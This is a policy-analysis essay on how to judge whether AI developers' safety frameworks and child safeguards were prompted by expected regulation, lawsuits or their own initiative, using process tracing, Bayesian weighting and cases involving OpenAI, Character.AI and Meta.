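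Suppose a safety test costs a company $8 million and earns $3 million from customers who value it, but only if the company offers it before the law requires it. On its own, the test loses $5 million. If the company waits and a law then forces it to build the test in a hurry, it pays $12 million. The expected cost of waiting is $12 million times the probability of the law, so acting early is cheaper once that probability exceeds about 42%.

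Suppose instead that the law would be stricter than the voluntary test and cost $50 million to obey, and that adopting the test would lower the law's probability from 40% to 25%. The expected saving is 15% of $50 million, or $7.5 million, which exceeds the $5 million loss, so the company adopts the test to make the law less likely. In both cases, the company would not run the test without the threat. But if the test earned $9 million from customers, a figure outsiders seldom know, the company would have adopted it anyway, and the government would get no credit under the but-for test.

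A company's reason for acting early also affects whether it keeps the measure. A company that was preparing for a law will keep the measure when the law takes effect, while one that was trying to prevent a law has less reason to keep it once the law is no longer likely.

Campaigners can add to the threat of regulation that companies respond to. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a company, a group of activists and a regulator. With no regulator, activists boycott the company to make it regulate itself. With a regulator, the company regulates itself to forestall a law, and activists boycott it to make the law more likely. Campaigners may therefore have helped to cause a voluntary measure that they dismiss as a way of dodging legislation.

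### Evidence from other industries

Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied voluntary environmental agreements in two European industries and found that the threat of legislation made companies willing to regulate themselves. Once the agreements had forestalled legislation, the government put only weak pressure on companies to carry them out, and results differed between the industries because the market rewarded compliance differently in each. This evidence suggests that a government can claim much of the credit for the existence of such an agreement and less for what it achieves, though two industries are too few to show how often threats work.

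The threat of regulation can also cause self-regulation to fail. *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Meyer, 2012) found this in a study of European freight transport that drew on 18 interviews. In the 1990s, Europe's road, rail and water carriers used many incompatible containers. Companies that combined rail and road transport met in a committee of the European Committee for Standardization and reached a preliminary agreement on a standard design in May 1997. The larger version would have held up to 33 of the pallets common in Europe, compared with 25 in the equivalent international container.

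In 2003 the European Commission proposed to recognise the container design as an official European standard and hinted that it might go further. It refused to explain how, and rumours spread that it would allow tax incentives, tie EU funding to the standard or phase out other containers. The industry believed the threat, and road hauliers, barge operators and shipping lines, which had stayed out of the committee's work, joined in to change the design or stop it. The committee never voted. Opponents lobbied the Council of the EU, which dropped the proposal, and the European Parliament, which narrowed the container so much that it would no longer have fitted the pallets. The Commission withdrew the plan in March 2008.

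Meyer blames the failure on two mistaken assumptions. The first is that companies always want to avoid regulation, but some of the rail and road companies may have welcomed a law that favoured their own design. The second is that more pressure produces more agreement, but the committee had agreed because it was a small group with similar needs, and the threat of regulation gave everyone else a reason to take part or object.

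This case differs from the usual one in ways that limit its lesson. Governments normally threaten something companies like less than the voluntary measure, but the Commission seemed to be threatening to impose the voluntary measure itself, which gave the measure's opponents a strong reason to block it. The committee had also not turned its agreement into a standard in six years, so the effort might have failed even if the Commission had not intervened. And a container standard requires rivals to agree on one design, whereas each AI developer writes its own frontier safety framework. Meyer's warning therefore applies most directly to shared AI standards, such as a common format for marking AI-generated images.

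Whether a company can prevent a law depends on how people respond to its voluntary measures. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. According to Malhotra (2019), the researchers first asked participants how strongly they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic food packaging. The researchers then described voluntary programmes in which half or all of the companies in an industry promised to use 30% or 70% recycled content in their containers, and asked again.

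Modest company programmes reduced support for strict rules in all three groups, and the share of companies taking part mattered more than how ambitious the programmes were. In simulations based on the answers, supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, in 16% when every company adopted the weak programme, and in 4% when every company adopted the strong one. Programmes that only half of the industry joined made little difference. These results reflect stated opinions about packaging, not votes in a legislature. A company's change of practice may also have the opposite effect, by persuading some people that the problem needs a law.

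The experiments fit what happened in California. By March 2025 only twelve of the twenty signatories of the Seoul commitments had published a framework, and the legislature gave inconsistent reporting as a reason for passing SB 53. If companies hoped voluntary frameworks would prevent a state law, they failed, though the frameworks may have made a light law look sufficient.

### Do adoptions bunch before deadlines?

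If companies act because of an expected requirement, they should tend to act shortly before it is due. If they act on their own initiative, their dates should be scattered or should follow events of their own, such as the release of a new model. Economists call a cluster of this kind bunching. The twelve frameworks that METR lists show it clearly:

| Period | New frameworks | Companies |
|---|---|---|
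| September 2023 to the Seoul summit in May 2024 | 3 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| After Seoul to January 2025 | 2 | Magic, Naver |
| February to March 2025 | 7 | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia |
| April to December 2025 | 0 | |

The signatories had promised to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Of the nine companies that published after Seoul, seven did so within a few weeks of that deadline. If the nine frameworks had been spread evenly over the nine months after Seoul, about one would have appeared in the last month. An earlier version of METR's list includes xAI's framework, which was then only a draft, but still places Nvidia among the companies without one, so Nvidia's came last.

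The deadline therefore affected when companies published. It is harder to say whether it affected how many published. A deadline can make companies publish earlier, but it can also delay them, since a company that is ready in October may wait for a summit in February. If the summit only brought forward frameworks that companies would soon have published anyway, fewer should have appeared afterwards. No more had appeared by December, but this is weak evidence because only eight signatories had yet to publish, and some of them may never have intended to.

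The Paris deadline was a promise to governments, not a law, so bunching before it is weak evidence that companies expected legislation. Some may still have signed the commitments because they expected legislation.

Documents that companies write to meet a deadline can lack substance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks and calculated that a company adopting all of its peers' leading practices would score 54%, three times the median. The frameworks resemble the weak but widely adopted programme in the packaging experiments, except that they were not adopted widely enough.

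Legal deadlines give a more direct test. The EU's duties for the most capable models took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement due a year later, and SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a rating of nine developers by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as the US and EU compliance deadlines approached. All five are American or American-owned and large enough that both laws probably matter to them.

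Of the four other developers in the index, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) had no published framework, and the reviewers urged the French company Mistral to publish a full one. But the five American companies had all published frameworks before either law applied, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the law from the effects of company size and habit. Mistral's case is also ambiguous because the EU Code of Practice requires signatories to give the European AI Office their full framework, but to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

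The wording of the updates is better evidence of the EU Code's influence than their dates. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, commits the company to a review at least once a year, or sooner if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it has been "materially undermined". The Code, finished two months earlier, uses both phrases for the same purpose and requires the same two-part assessment of adequacy and adherence. Google DeepMind's clause also refers to "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models. The yearly review is weak evidence, because Amazon had already promised one in February 2025, but the shared phrases are much harder to explain without the Code.

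Google DeepMind also added harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks, and the Code lists it as a risk that signatories must assess. OpenAI's 2023 framework, by contrast, covered persuasion, but the version it adopted in April 2025 did not. METR still listed that version in December, although OpenAI had signed the Code. METR cautions that a company may keep separate documents for compliance, so its public framework may not show everything it does to satisfy a regulator. On this evidence, the EU deserves credit for particular clauses in Google DeepMind's framework, but not for every framework that grew longer in 2025.

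### Does the measure apply everywhere or only where required?

A measure that a company takes in only one jurisdiction is probably a response to that jurisdiction's rules, since a company that believes in a measure has little reason to limit it to one place. For example, OpenAI decided to verify ages only in Italy, though the Italian regulator had already acted.

Worldwide use of a measure is only weak evidence that regulation did not prompt it. A company may apply a measure everywhere because it believes in it, or because running one version of a product is cheaper than running several. Training a frontier model is so expensive that developers rarely make a separate one for Europe, and a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon covers every country. Safety frameworks therefore apply worldwide whatever prompted them. Measures added to the finished product, such as age checks,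 labels and objection forms, are easier to switch on country by country, so comparing their use across countries gives better evidence of what prompted them.

If a company changes its product everywhere because it expects one government's rule, that government can claim credit beyond its own territory. Google, for example, introduced its image watermark well before the EU's marking duty and did not limit it to Europe. The watermark's use outside Europe does not show whether Google acted on its own initiative or was preparing for several governments' expected rules with one system.

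Companies sometimes separate their legal compliance measures from their voluntary ones. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Measures that appear only in the voluntary policy are hard to attribute to SB 53. The law may account for those in the compliance document, though Anthropic had already been taking many of them by choice.

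### Does it weaken when the threat recedes?

If companies adopted a safeguard because they feared a law, they will probably loosen it, or at least stop extending it, when the law becomes less likely. Regulation became less likely for American developers when Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, and again when President Trump repealed President Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025. That order had required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government.

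Companies kept publishing frameworks after both events, with seven appearing in February and March 2025. By then, nine of the eleven American signatories of the Seoul commitments had published a framework, compared with three of the other nine signatories, although regulatory pressure had declined most in the United States. Expected American rules were therefore probably not the main reason these companies published.

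The companies may also have acted because they had publicly promised to do so by a set date, or because European regulation was still on its way. Most of them sell in Europe, where officials and outside experts were then drafting the Code of Practice. The veto may also have reduced the threat of regulation less than it seemed to, since the governor immediately convened an expert group and signed SB 53 a year later.

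Some policies became looser. On 15 October 2024, Anthropic issued a new version of its policy that lengthened the maximum interval between evaluations from three months to six. This was only 16 days after the veto, too soon for a full rewrite to be a response. In April 2025, less than three months after the repeal, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. The timing is consistent with a weaker threat of regulation, but OpenAI gave competition as its reason.

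By 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits, according to the Future of Life Institute. Some of them cited competitors. The same four were among the five companies that published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Anticipatory compliance alone would not predict this, because the companies strengthened one part of their policies and weakened another under the same legal pressure.

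Legal requirements may explain the difference. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework and follow it, but not to promise a pause. Signatories of the EU Code agree to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable by criteria they set themselves. Companies could therefore satisfy both with a longer document and a weaker pledge. Companies may also have promised less because SB 53 makes their frameworks enforceable, but competition better explains the changes at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's change came months before the bill passed, so enforceability cannot explain it. Enforceability does not easily explain Anthropic's February 2026 change either, because Anthropic's pledge was in its voluntary policy, outside its compliance document.

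A company that keeps a safeguard after the threat of regulation fades did not necessarily adopt it on its own initiative. Once the company has hired staff and built tests, keeping them may cost little, and withdrawing a published policy attracts criticism. Analysts should therefore look for small changes, such as longer intervals between tests or vaguer thresholds, as well as outright withdrawal.

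### What staff tell researchers

Evidence from inside companies can show what staff expected, which dates alone cannot. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of people who work on AI in industry. Most relied on interviews, and only two were controlled experiments. Staff who wanted their employers to spend more on responsible AI often cited legal risk, including from rules not yet in effect, such as the EU's AI Act. This argument worked especially well in organisations with strong legal and compliance departments. Deng and colleagues conclude that the prospect of scrutiny often leads companies to write internal policies, create specialised jobs and allocate money before anyone enforces a rule.

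In these accounts, an expected law helps staff who already wanted the safeguard win the argument for it. They might have lost without the law, and the company might have produced only paperwork if no staff had wanted the safeguard, so neither the staff nor the law should get all the credit. If both were necessary, the Shapley rule divides the credit equally between them.

The review offers less support for this mechanism than its size suggests. It cites only six of its 161 studies to show that regulation is a powerful way to win investment, although many of the others may not have examined the question. Only nine studies included participants from Asia. Most of the studies dealt with older kinds of AI, such as systems that score loan applications, so Deng and colleagues call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft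 Research, part of a developer that has its own framework.

Employees who want a budget may also exaggerate the threat of regulation, warning that a law is coming even when a lawyer would consider it unlikely. Internal documents can therefore overstate the influence of expected regulation, while public announcements may understate it because companies like to appear principled. An analyst with only one kind of source should allow for its bias.

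### Can expected regulation explain anything?

Critics can object that an analyst could attribute any voluntary measure to expected regulation, because some legislature is always considering an AI bill. If a company keeps the measure after the bill fails, the analyst can claim that the company expects another.

A claim that a company adopted a measure because it expected regulation should be specific enough to be proved wrong. The analyst should name the expected rule, show that the company knew of it when it made the decision, and identify features of the measure that match the rule and that the company had little other reason to include. Google DeepMind's update clause meets these conditions. The company had signed the Code before publishing the clause, and the clause uses the Code's phrases.

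Expected regulation may have made OpenAI readier to adopt its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, but it explains little about what the framework contained. President Biden had issued his executive order on AI in October, and EU negotiators agreed on the outline of the AI Act about ten days before OpenAI published the framework. Both events support the general claim that OpenAI expected more oversight. But the framework's main feature was a requirement to stop at particular capability levels, which the executive order did not impose, and ten days was too short a time to write the framework in response to the EU deal. The framework more closely matches the proposal ARC Evals made that September.

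Anthropic's 2023 policy raises a different difficulty because it names government proposals as an influence. A company can take an idea from a proposal without fearing that the proposal will become law. In that case, the officials who wrote the proposal deserve credit for the idea, but the shadow of hierarchy (the threat of legislation) played no part. Evidence that a company's lawyers had assessed the likely cost of a rule would suggest that the threat influenced the company, while a mention in a list of influences is compatible with either explanation.

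Expected regulation does not explain the introduction of model cards. Mitchell and colleagues proposed them two and a half years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, when no pending or foreseeable bill would have required such a document for every released model. An analyst who still credited expected regulation would have to identify the rule the Google researchers expected.

A company's claim that it acted on its own initiative also needs evidence, because anyone can describe any measure as a matter of conviction. The company should be able to point to plans that predate the proposed rule, or to burdens it accepted where no government was likely to act. Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause meets the second test, since no government was close to requiring a pause. But Anthropic weakened the pledge in 2026, when laws on frontier AI were multiplying, so the strength of a company's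 initiative can also change over time.

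## Tracing a decision through documents, testimony and court records

When a company introduces a safeguard soon after being sued, it may say the safeguard was long planned, while the plaintiff may credit the suit. Process tracing is a method for choosing between such accounts. The analyst works out what evidence each explanation would have left and then looks for it. Political scientists use the method for single cases, where they cannot run an experiment or compare hundreds of similar events. Collier (2011) writes in *Understanding Process Tracing* that scholars often invoke the method without understanding it well or applying it rigorously.

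### The steps

Suppose a chatbot company announces an age check a week after a family sues it.

1. The analyst states the rival explanations. The suit may have caused the age check, the company may already have scheduled it, or a regulator may have demanded it in private.
2. The analyst lists the traces that each explanation predicts. If the suit caused the check, engineers probably started work after the filing, and the design may match what the family asked for. If the company had already scheduled it, there should be an earlier plan, a budget or a contract with an age-verification firm.
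3. The analyst searches equally hard for the traces of every explanation and records which are missing. A missing trace counts against an explanation only if the analyst would probably have found it. Outsiders rarely see company budgets, so not finding one means little.
4. The analyst adjusts their confidence in each explanation according to how much better it predicted the evidence than its rivals did.

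Anyone who reads the documents before making the list can usually fit them to a favourite explanation. Collier also emphasises describing the sequence of events carefully, since an analyst who gets the order wrong will probably get the causes wrong too.

### Four kinds of test

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four tests in 1997, and Collier's account explains what passing or failing each one implies.

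A straw-in-the-wind test provides weak evidence for or against an explanation. The company announced its age check a week after the suit, which is somewhat more likely if the suit influenced the decision, but technology companies often announce new features anyway.

A hoop test is one that an explanation must pass to remain possible. If the suit caused the decision, the company must have known about the suit, or at least expected it, before deciding. Passing this test doesn't show that the suit was the cause, because the company would also have known about the suit if it had planned the check long before.

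A smoking-gun test is a search for evidence that would strongly confirm an explanation if found but hardly weaken it if missing. An example is an email in which the chief executive orders an age check "because of the lawsuit". Such an email may not exist even if the lawsuit did prompt the order, since executives may give orders in person or avoid putting them in writing.

A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. Minutes showing that executives rejected the age check in May and approved it in September solely because of the suit would come close to meeting this standard. Such evidence is rare, so analysts usually have to combine a hoop test with a smoking-gun test.

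### Weighing the evidence with Bayes' rule

Few real documents fit these categories exactly. An article in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (2014) notes that the four tests draw informally on Bayesian logic, which treats the strength of evidence as a matter of degree. Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the explanation is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

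Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that the lawsuit caused the age check. The analyst judges the quick announcement three times as likely if the suit caused the age check as if it did not, so the odds rise to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Then someone finds a roadmap, dated before the suit, that lists the age check. The analyst judges this evidence five times as likely if the suit did not cause the age check as if it did, so the odds fall to 3 to 5, or 37.5%. They don't fall to zero because companies often drop things from their roadmaps, and the suit may have kept the company from dropping this one.

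The result also depends on the starting odds. With the same two pieces of evidence, an analyst who began at 25% would end at about 17%, and one who began at 75% would end at about 64%. A report should therefore state the ratios separately, so that readers can apply them to their own starting odds.

The four tests correspond to different pairs of probabilities. The figures below are invented, and each row starts from 50%.

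| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the suit caused the check | Chance if it did not | Confidence if found | Confidence if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 2% | 98% | 5% |

An analyst may multiply likelihood ratios together only when the pieces of evidence are independent. Eight US states filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, but Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states coordinated, shared the same counsel and filed complaints with large identical passages. If one complaint doubled the odds that an allegation was true, eight independent complaints would move even odds to 256 to 1, but eight copies of one complaint would move them only to 2 to 1.

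### Ranking the sources

Sources differ in how well they show why a company did something. This ranking runs from strongest to weakest:

| Source | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal emails and messages | Who proposed or refused a measure at the time, and why | Staff may pass on hearsay, and outsiders seldom see the full exchange |
| Version histories | When a policy or product changed, and exactly how | They rarely give reasons |
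| Sworn testimony | An insider's explanation, which opposing lawyers can challenge | Memories fade, and witnesses may have a stake in the outcome |
| Lobbying filings | Which bills a company paid to influence, and when | They usually omit the company's position |
| Press statements | What a company promised, and by what date | A claim about motive costs nothing to make |

Emails rank first as evidence because the people who wrote them were trying to get something done and mostly did not expect outsiders to read them. Testimony is given after the event by people who know what is at stake, although lying under oath is a crime. Lobbying reports to Congress list bills and spending but not which side the company took, so a company that lobbied on a chatbot bill may have wanted to pass it, weaken it or block it.

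Which source is the best evidence depends on the question. Version histories are the best evidence of when a safeguard changed, provided the analyst has the earlier version. For example, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*, OpenAI's 2022 behaviour guidelines told ChatGPT to refuse a category of dangerous request, and the Raine family claims in its suit against the company that later updates softened this protection. Anyone with both versions can check whether the wording changed, but the claim that the change made ChatGPT less safe is an allegation.

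### ChatGPT's protections for teenagers

The Raines, whose teenage son had used ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), it was the first suit of its kind against the company. OpenAI released parental controls within five weeks of the filing.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 August | 44 state attorneys general warn AI companies about chatbots and children |
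| 26 August | The Raine family sues; OpenAI writes that parental controls will come "soon" |
| 2 September | OpenAI promises the controls within a month |
| 5 September | The attorneys general of California and Delaware write to OpenAI |
| 11 September | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) orders seven companies, including OpenAI, to answer questions about chatbots and children |
| 16 September | OpenAI announces that it is building age prediction |
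| 29 September | OpenAI releases the parental controls |
| 13 October | California's governor signs one chatbot bill and vetoes another |

Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen's Death* (2025) links the controls to the suit by their timing, as most press accounts did. That timing fits several explanations. The suit and its publicity may have prompted the controls, OpenAI may have been building them anyway, officials may have demanded them, or the company may have been following other platforms.

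The best evidence for crediting the suit comes from OpenAI itself. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day the family filed, the company explained that it had planned to share more after its next major update, but that recent cases had persuaded it to write sooner. This is nearly conclusive evidence about the timing of the announcement, but it doesn't show why OpenAI decided to build parental controls. The company also referred to "cases", not to a lawsuit. Since the suit and the press coverage of it appeared together, journalists share whatever credit the family earns.

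The content of the changes also suggests that the suit influenced them. The family asked the court to order age verification, parental controls and alerts to parents, and OpenAI had announced a version of each within three weeks. These are obvious remedies that a company might have chosen on its own, so the match is only moderately strong evidence. OpenAI did not adopt a more unusual demand, regular audits by an independent monitor.

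### Evidence of earlier plans

The evidence that OpenAI was already building the controls comes mostly from OpenAI. On 2 September 2025, the company wrote in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it had begun building more ways for families to use ChatGPT together "earlier this year". It gave no month and cited no document. That description could also fit a shared family account with no protective purpose.

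A company would probably make this claim whether or not the suit had caused the change. Suppose the chance that it makes the claim is 90% if the controls were already on their way and 60% if they were not. In the illustration above, the claim would then lower the probability that the suit caused the change from 75% to 67%, whereas the dated roadmap lowered it to 37.5%. OpenAI could strengthen its case considerably by publishing a plan from before 26 August.

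Some older measures have firmer dates. OpenAI's post of 26 August lists reminders to take a break during long sessions as an existing feature, so the suit cannot have caused them. OpenAI and Common Sense Media, an advocacy group for children's online safety, announced a partnership on guidance for teenagers and families in January 2024. The Garante demanded age verification in Italy in April 2023, so the idea predates the events of 2025, though those events may explain why OpenAI extended age checks to other countries.

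The pace of the work leaves it unclear how much OpenAI had done before the suit. The controls let parents link their account to their child's, change settings and receive alerts by email, text message and push notification after trained staff have reviewed the conversation. Building this in 34 days would be fast, which suggests that some work started earlier. But the design was still changing in September. On 2 September OpenAI listed four functions. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) added blackout hours and described them as new. The version released on 29 September also let parents switch off voice mode and image generation. A product finished before the suit would probably not have gained features so late.

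### Officials, legislators and other platforms

The FTC's orders and the letter of 5 September fail a hoop test as causes of the original promise because both came after it. But the two attorneys general who wrote that letter had influence over OpenAI well before they sent it. The Independent's *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety* reports that they had spent months reviewing the company's restructuring plans, and that OpenAI dropped its initial plan in May after discussions with their offices. They also met OpenAI's lawyers in the week of the 2 September announcement, though the public record does not show whether the meeting or the announcement came first. The letter from 44 attorneys general passes the test on dates, but according to Newsmax's *AGs Warn OpenAI After Reports of Chatbot-Linked Deaths* (2025), it concerned sexually suggestive and manipulative conversations,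 while OpenAI's post the next day was mainly about users in distress.

Officials have a better claim to credit for the later additions. OpenAI wrote on 16 September that it had spent two weeks expanding its conversations with experts, advocacy groups and policymakers, and blackout hours appeared at that point. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) names Common Sense Media and the attorneys general of California and Delaware among those who helped inform its approach. This acknowledgement is weaker evidence than Anthropic's 2023 credit to ARC Evals, because OpenAI still needed the two attorneys general to accept its restructuring, which gave it a reason to thank them.

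California's legislature considered two bills for most of 2025. SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users at risk and to remind minors at least every three hours to take a break. AB 1064, which the governor vetoed, would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably cause certain harms. Neither bill called for the linked parent accounts that OpenAI built, though the bills may have made it keener to act. Common Sense Media sponsored AB 1064 while advising OpenAI, which gave the bill's supporters a second way to influence the product.

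OpenAI may also have been catching up with its peers. Vaishnavi J (2025), a youth safety consultant, points out in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* that age prediction was already common on other platforms. YouTube, for example, had begun estimating the ages of its American users in August. Catching up explains age prediction better than it explains alerts to parents about a child in distress, which were much less common and correspond closely to the subject of the Raine suit.

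On this evidence, the suit and its publicity very likely (perhaps 90%) determined when OpenAI announced its plans, and probably (perhaps 70%) brought the controls forward by at least three months. Without the suit, there seems to be perhaps a 15% chance that OpenAI would still have had no parental controls by the end of 2026, because legislators, attorneys general and the practice of other platforms all put pressure on it to add them. These figures are judgements, and a single internal schedule could greatly change the 70% estimate.

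### The earlier suits against Character.AI

Character.AI, whose users talk to fictional characters, went through a similar sequence a year before OpenAI. A mother sued it in October 2024, and a second suit followed in Texas in December. Days later the company announced a separate model for users under 18 and a notice after an hour's use, and it promised parental controls for early 2025. In March 2025 it introduced a weekly summary for parents of their teenager's activity.

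OpenAI could see what had happened to Character.AI, so the two companies' adoption of similar measures after similar suits does not provide two independent pieces of evidence that suits cause safeguards. The comparison also complicates the Raine family's claim to credit. Bloomberg Government reported that, by the time they sued, the judge in the earlier case had allowed most of the claims against Character.AI to proceed and had rejected its argument that the First Amendment protected chatbot output. OpenAI's lawyers had good reason to notice. If the company did start work on its controls earlier in 2025, the Character.AI litigation may have been part of the reason, and some of the credit would move from the Raines to the family in that case.

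Character.AI took about five months after the first suit to release a tool for parents, while OpenAI took 34 days. This is weak evidence that OpenAI had a head start, because it also had more staff.

State governments began suing OpenAI only in 2026, too late to have caused the 2025 controls. *Florida sues OpenAI, alleging it's unsafe for children* (Gold, 2026) describes the first of these suits, which Florida filed on 1 June 2026, alleging that OpenAI lacks effective parental controls. Eleven weeks later, OpenAI launched a separate version of the chatbot for teenagers (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, OpenAI, 2026). An analyst could use the same method to test whether Florida deserves credit for that product, starting with whether work on it began before June.

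KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) covers a suit of 17 November that alleges the new version's safeguards are easy to bypass. The claims in the other state suits are also allegations. KLCC reports that OpenAI's response was nearly identical to its statement about the October suits. Such repetition adds little new evidence, whether it comes from the company or the states.

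### What Musk v. OpenAI disclosed

Lawsuits can also bring out evidence about safeguards that nobody sued over. Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, sued the company in 2024, claiming that it had betrayed its nonprofit mission. The case was tried in federal court in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims.

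Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* reports that Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a recorded deposition that Altman, the chief executive, had not been truthful about whether a new model needed review by the deployment safety board, the internal group that evaluates risky releases. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board of directors had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication with them, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that the deployment of GPT-4 in India was among the red flags that led the board to dismiss Altman briefly in 2023.

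Murati's sworn testimony supports the view that OpenAI's safety board was a real constraint, which some executives wanted to respect and others, by her account, tried to avoid. She had clashed with Altman, which is some reason for caution. But she also testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive, so simple hostility doesn't explain her account.

At trial, Musk's lawyer asked an expert on nonprofit governance to assume that Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Piedmont Exedra explains that the expert's role was to say what such facts would mean if Musk proved them. His answers are therefore not evidence that the review was skipped, though a newspaper could easily suggest otherwise by quoting them without the assumption.

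Musk's loss is weak evidence of who was right, and it does not make Murati's account less credible. His claims concerned OpenAI's charitable mission, and the judge had warned the lawyers that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

### What New Mexico's case against Meta disclosed

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it failed to protect children on Facebook and Instagram. Through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents, his office obtained employees' emails and messages about Meta's chatbots. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes the messages that became public in January 2026.

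The records are unusually clear about who wanted safeguards. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic chatbots that posed as minors, and Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, thought the company's approach to sexualised companions unwise. In March 2024 an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for controls that would let parents turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of the AI group had refused, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive.

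The evidence about Zuckerberg is weaker because the employee was repeating what managers had said about his decision, and the filing contains no message that he wrote. According to a summary of a February meeting, he wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed". But according to another message, he wanted to block explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers and to stop adults using underage characters for romance. Meta cited the same documents to argue that he had supported safeguards, and accused the state of "cherry-picking". Together, these secondhand accounts suggest that he backed some restrictions but refused parental controls.

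If that is right, the credit for Meta's later changes can be divided fairly precisely. Its own safety staff proposed parental controls by March 2024 and failed to get them. In August 2025 Reuters revealed internal guidelines that permitted romantic conversations with children, and Meta said it was changing its policies. In October it promised to let parents switch off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters, and in January 2026, shortly before the New Mexico trial, it suspended teenagers' access to those characters until a new version was ready. The staff's advice alone had not been enough for well over a year, so Meta probably would not have acted when it did without outside pressure. Reporters, members of Congress, the FTC and New Mexico all applied pressure, and the 2024 documents cannot show whose mattered most.

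The court's findings are narrower than the state's case. Fortune (2026) reported that in March a jury found Meta's platforms harmful to children's mental health and imposed a $375 million penalty. On 6 August 2026 Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal wrong against the community, and ordered it to pay $567 million more. Neither finding depends on who refused parental controls for chatbots, so the claim about who refused them remains an allegation, though documents support it.

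The judge's order created a chatbot safeguard. Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*, report that Meta must prevent children in the state from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots under a five-year decree. Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, add that the measures apply only in New Mexico and that Meta has no deadline for introducing them and will appeal. Because Meta had already suspended teenagers' access in January, the order mainly makes the restriction harder to reverse, as SB 53 did for safety frameworks.

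### What court records leave out

Court records give outsiders their best view of decisions inside companies, but lawyers trying to win a case choose which documents to quote. If a company's executives adopted all but four of the forty measures its safety staff proposed, a plaintiff's filing might quote only the four refusals, and every quotation would be genuine. In another case over harm to a young user, Meta said that the plaintiff's lawyers had "selectively cited" its documents (Los Angeles Times, *Trial starts in L.A. lawsuit*, 2026). Defendants select too, so an analyst should read both sides' filings and look for full email threads, which courts sometimes publish as exhibits.

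Under legal privilege, companies can generally withhold confidential communications with their lawyers about legal advice, so court records understate the influence of lawsuits and expected laws. If OpenAI's lawyers told executives that parental controls would reduce the risk from the Raine suit, that advice might be the best proof that the suit caused the company to add the controls, and the family would probably never see it. An analyst who finds no discussion of legal risk in a company's published emails should not count that as evidence against the influence of lawsuits or expected laws.

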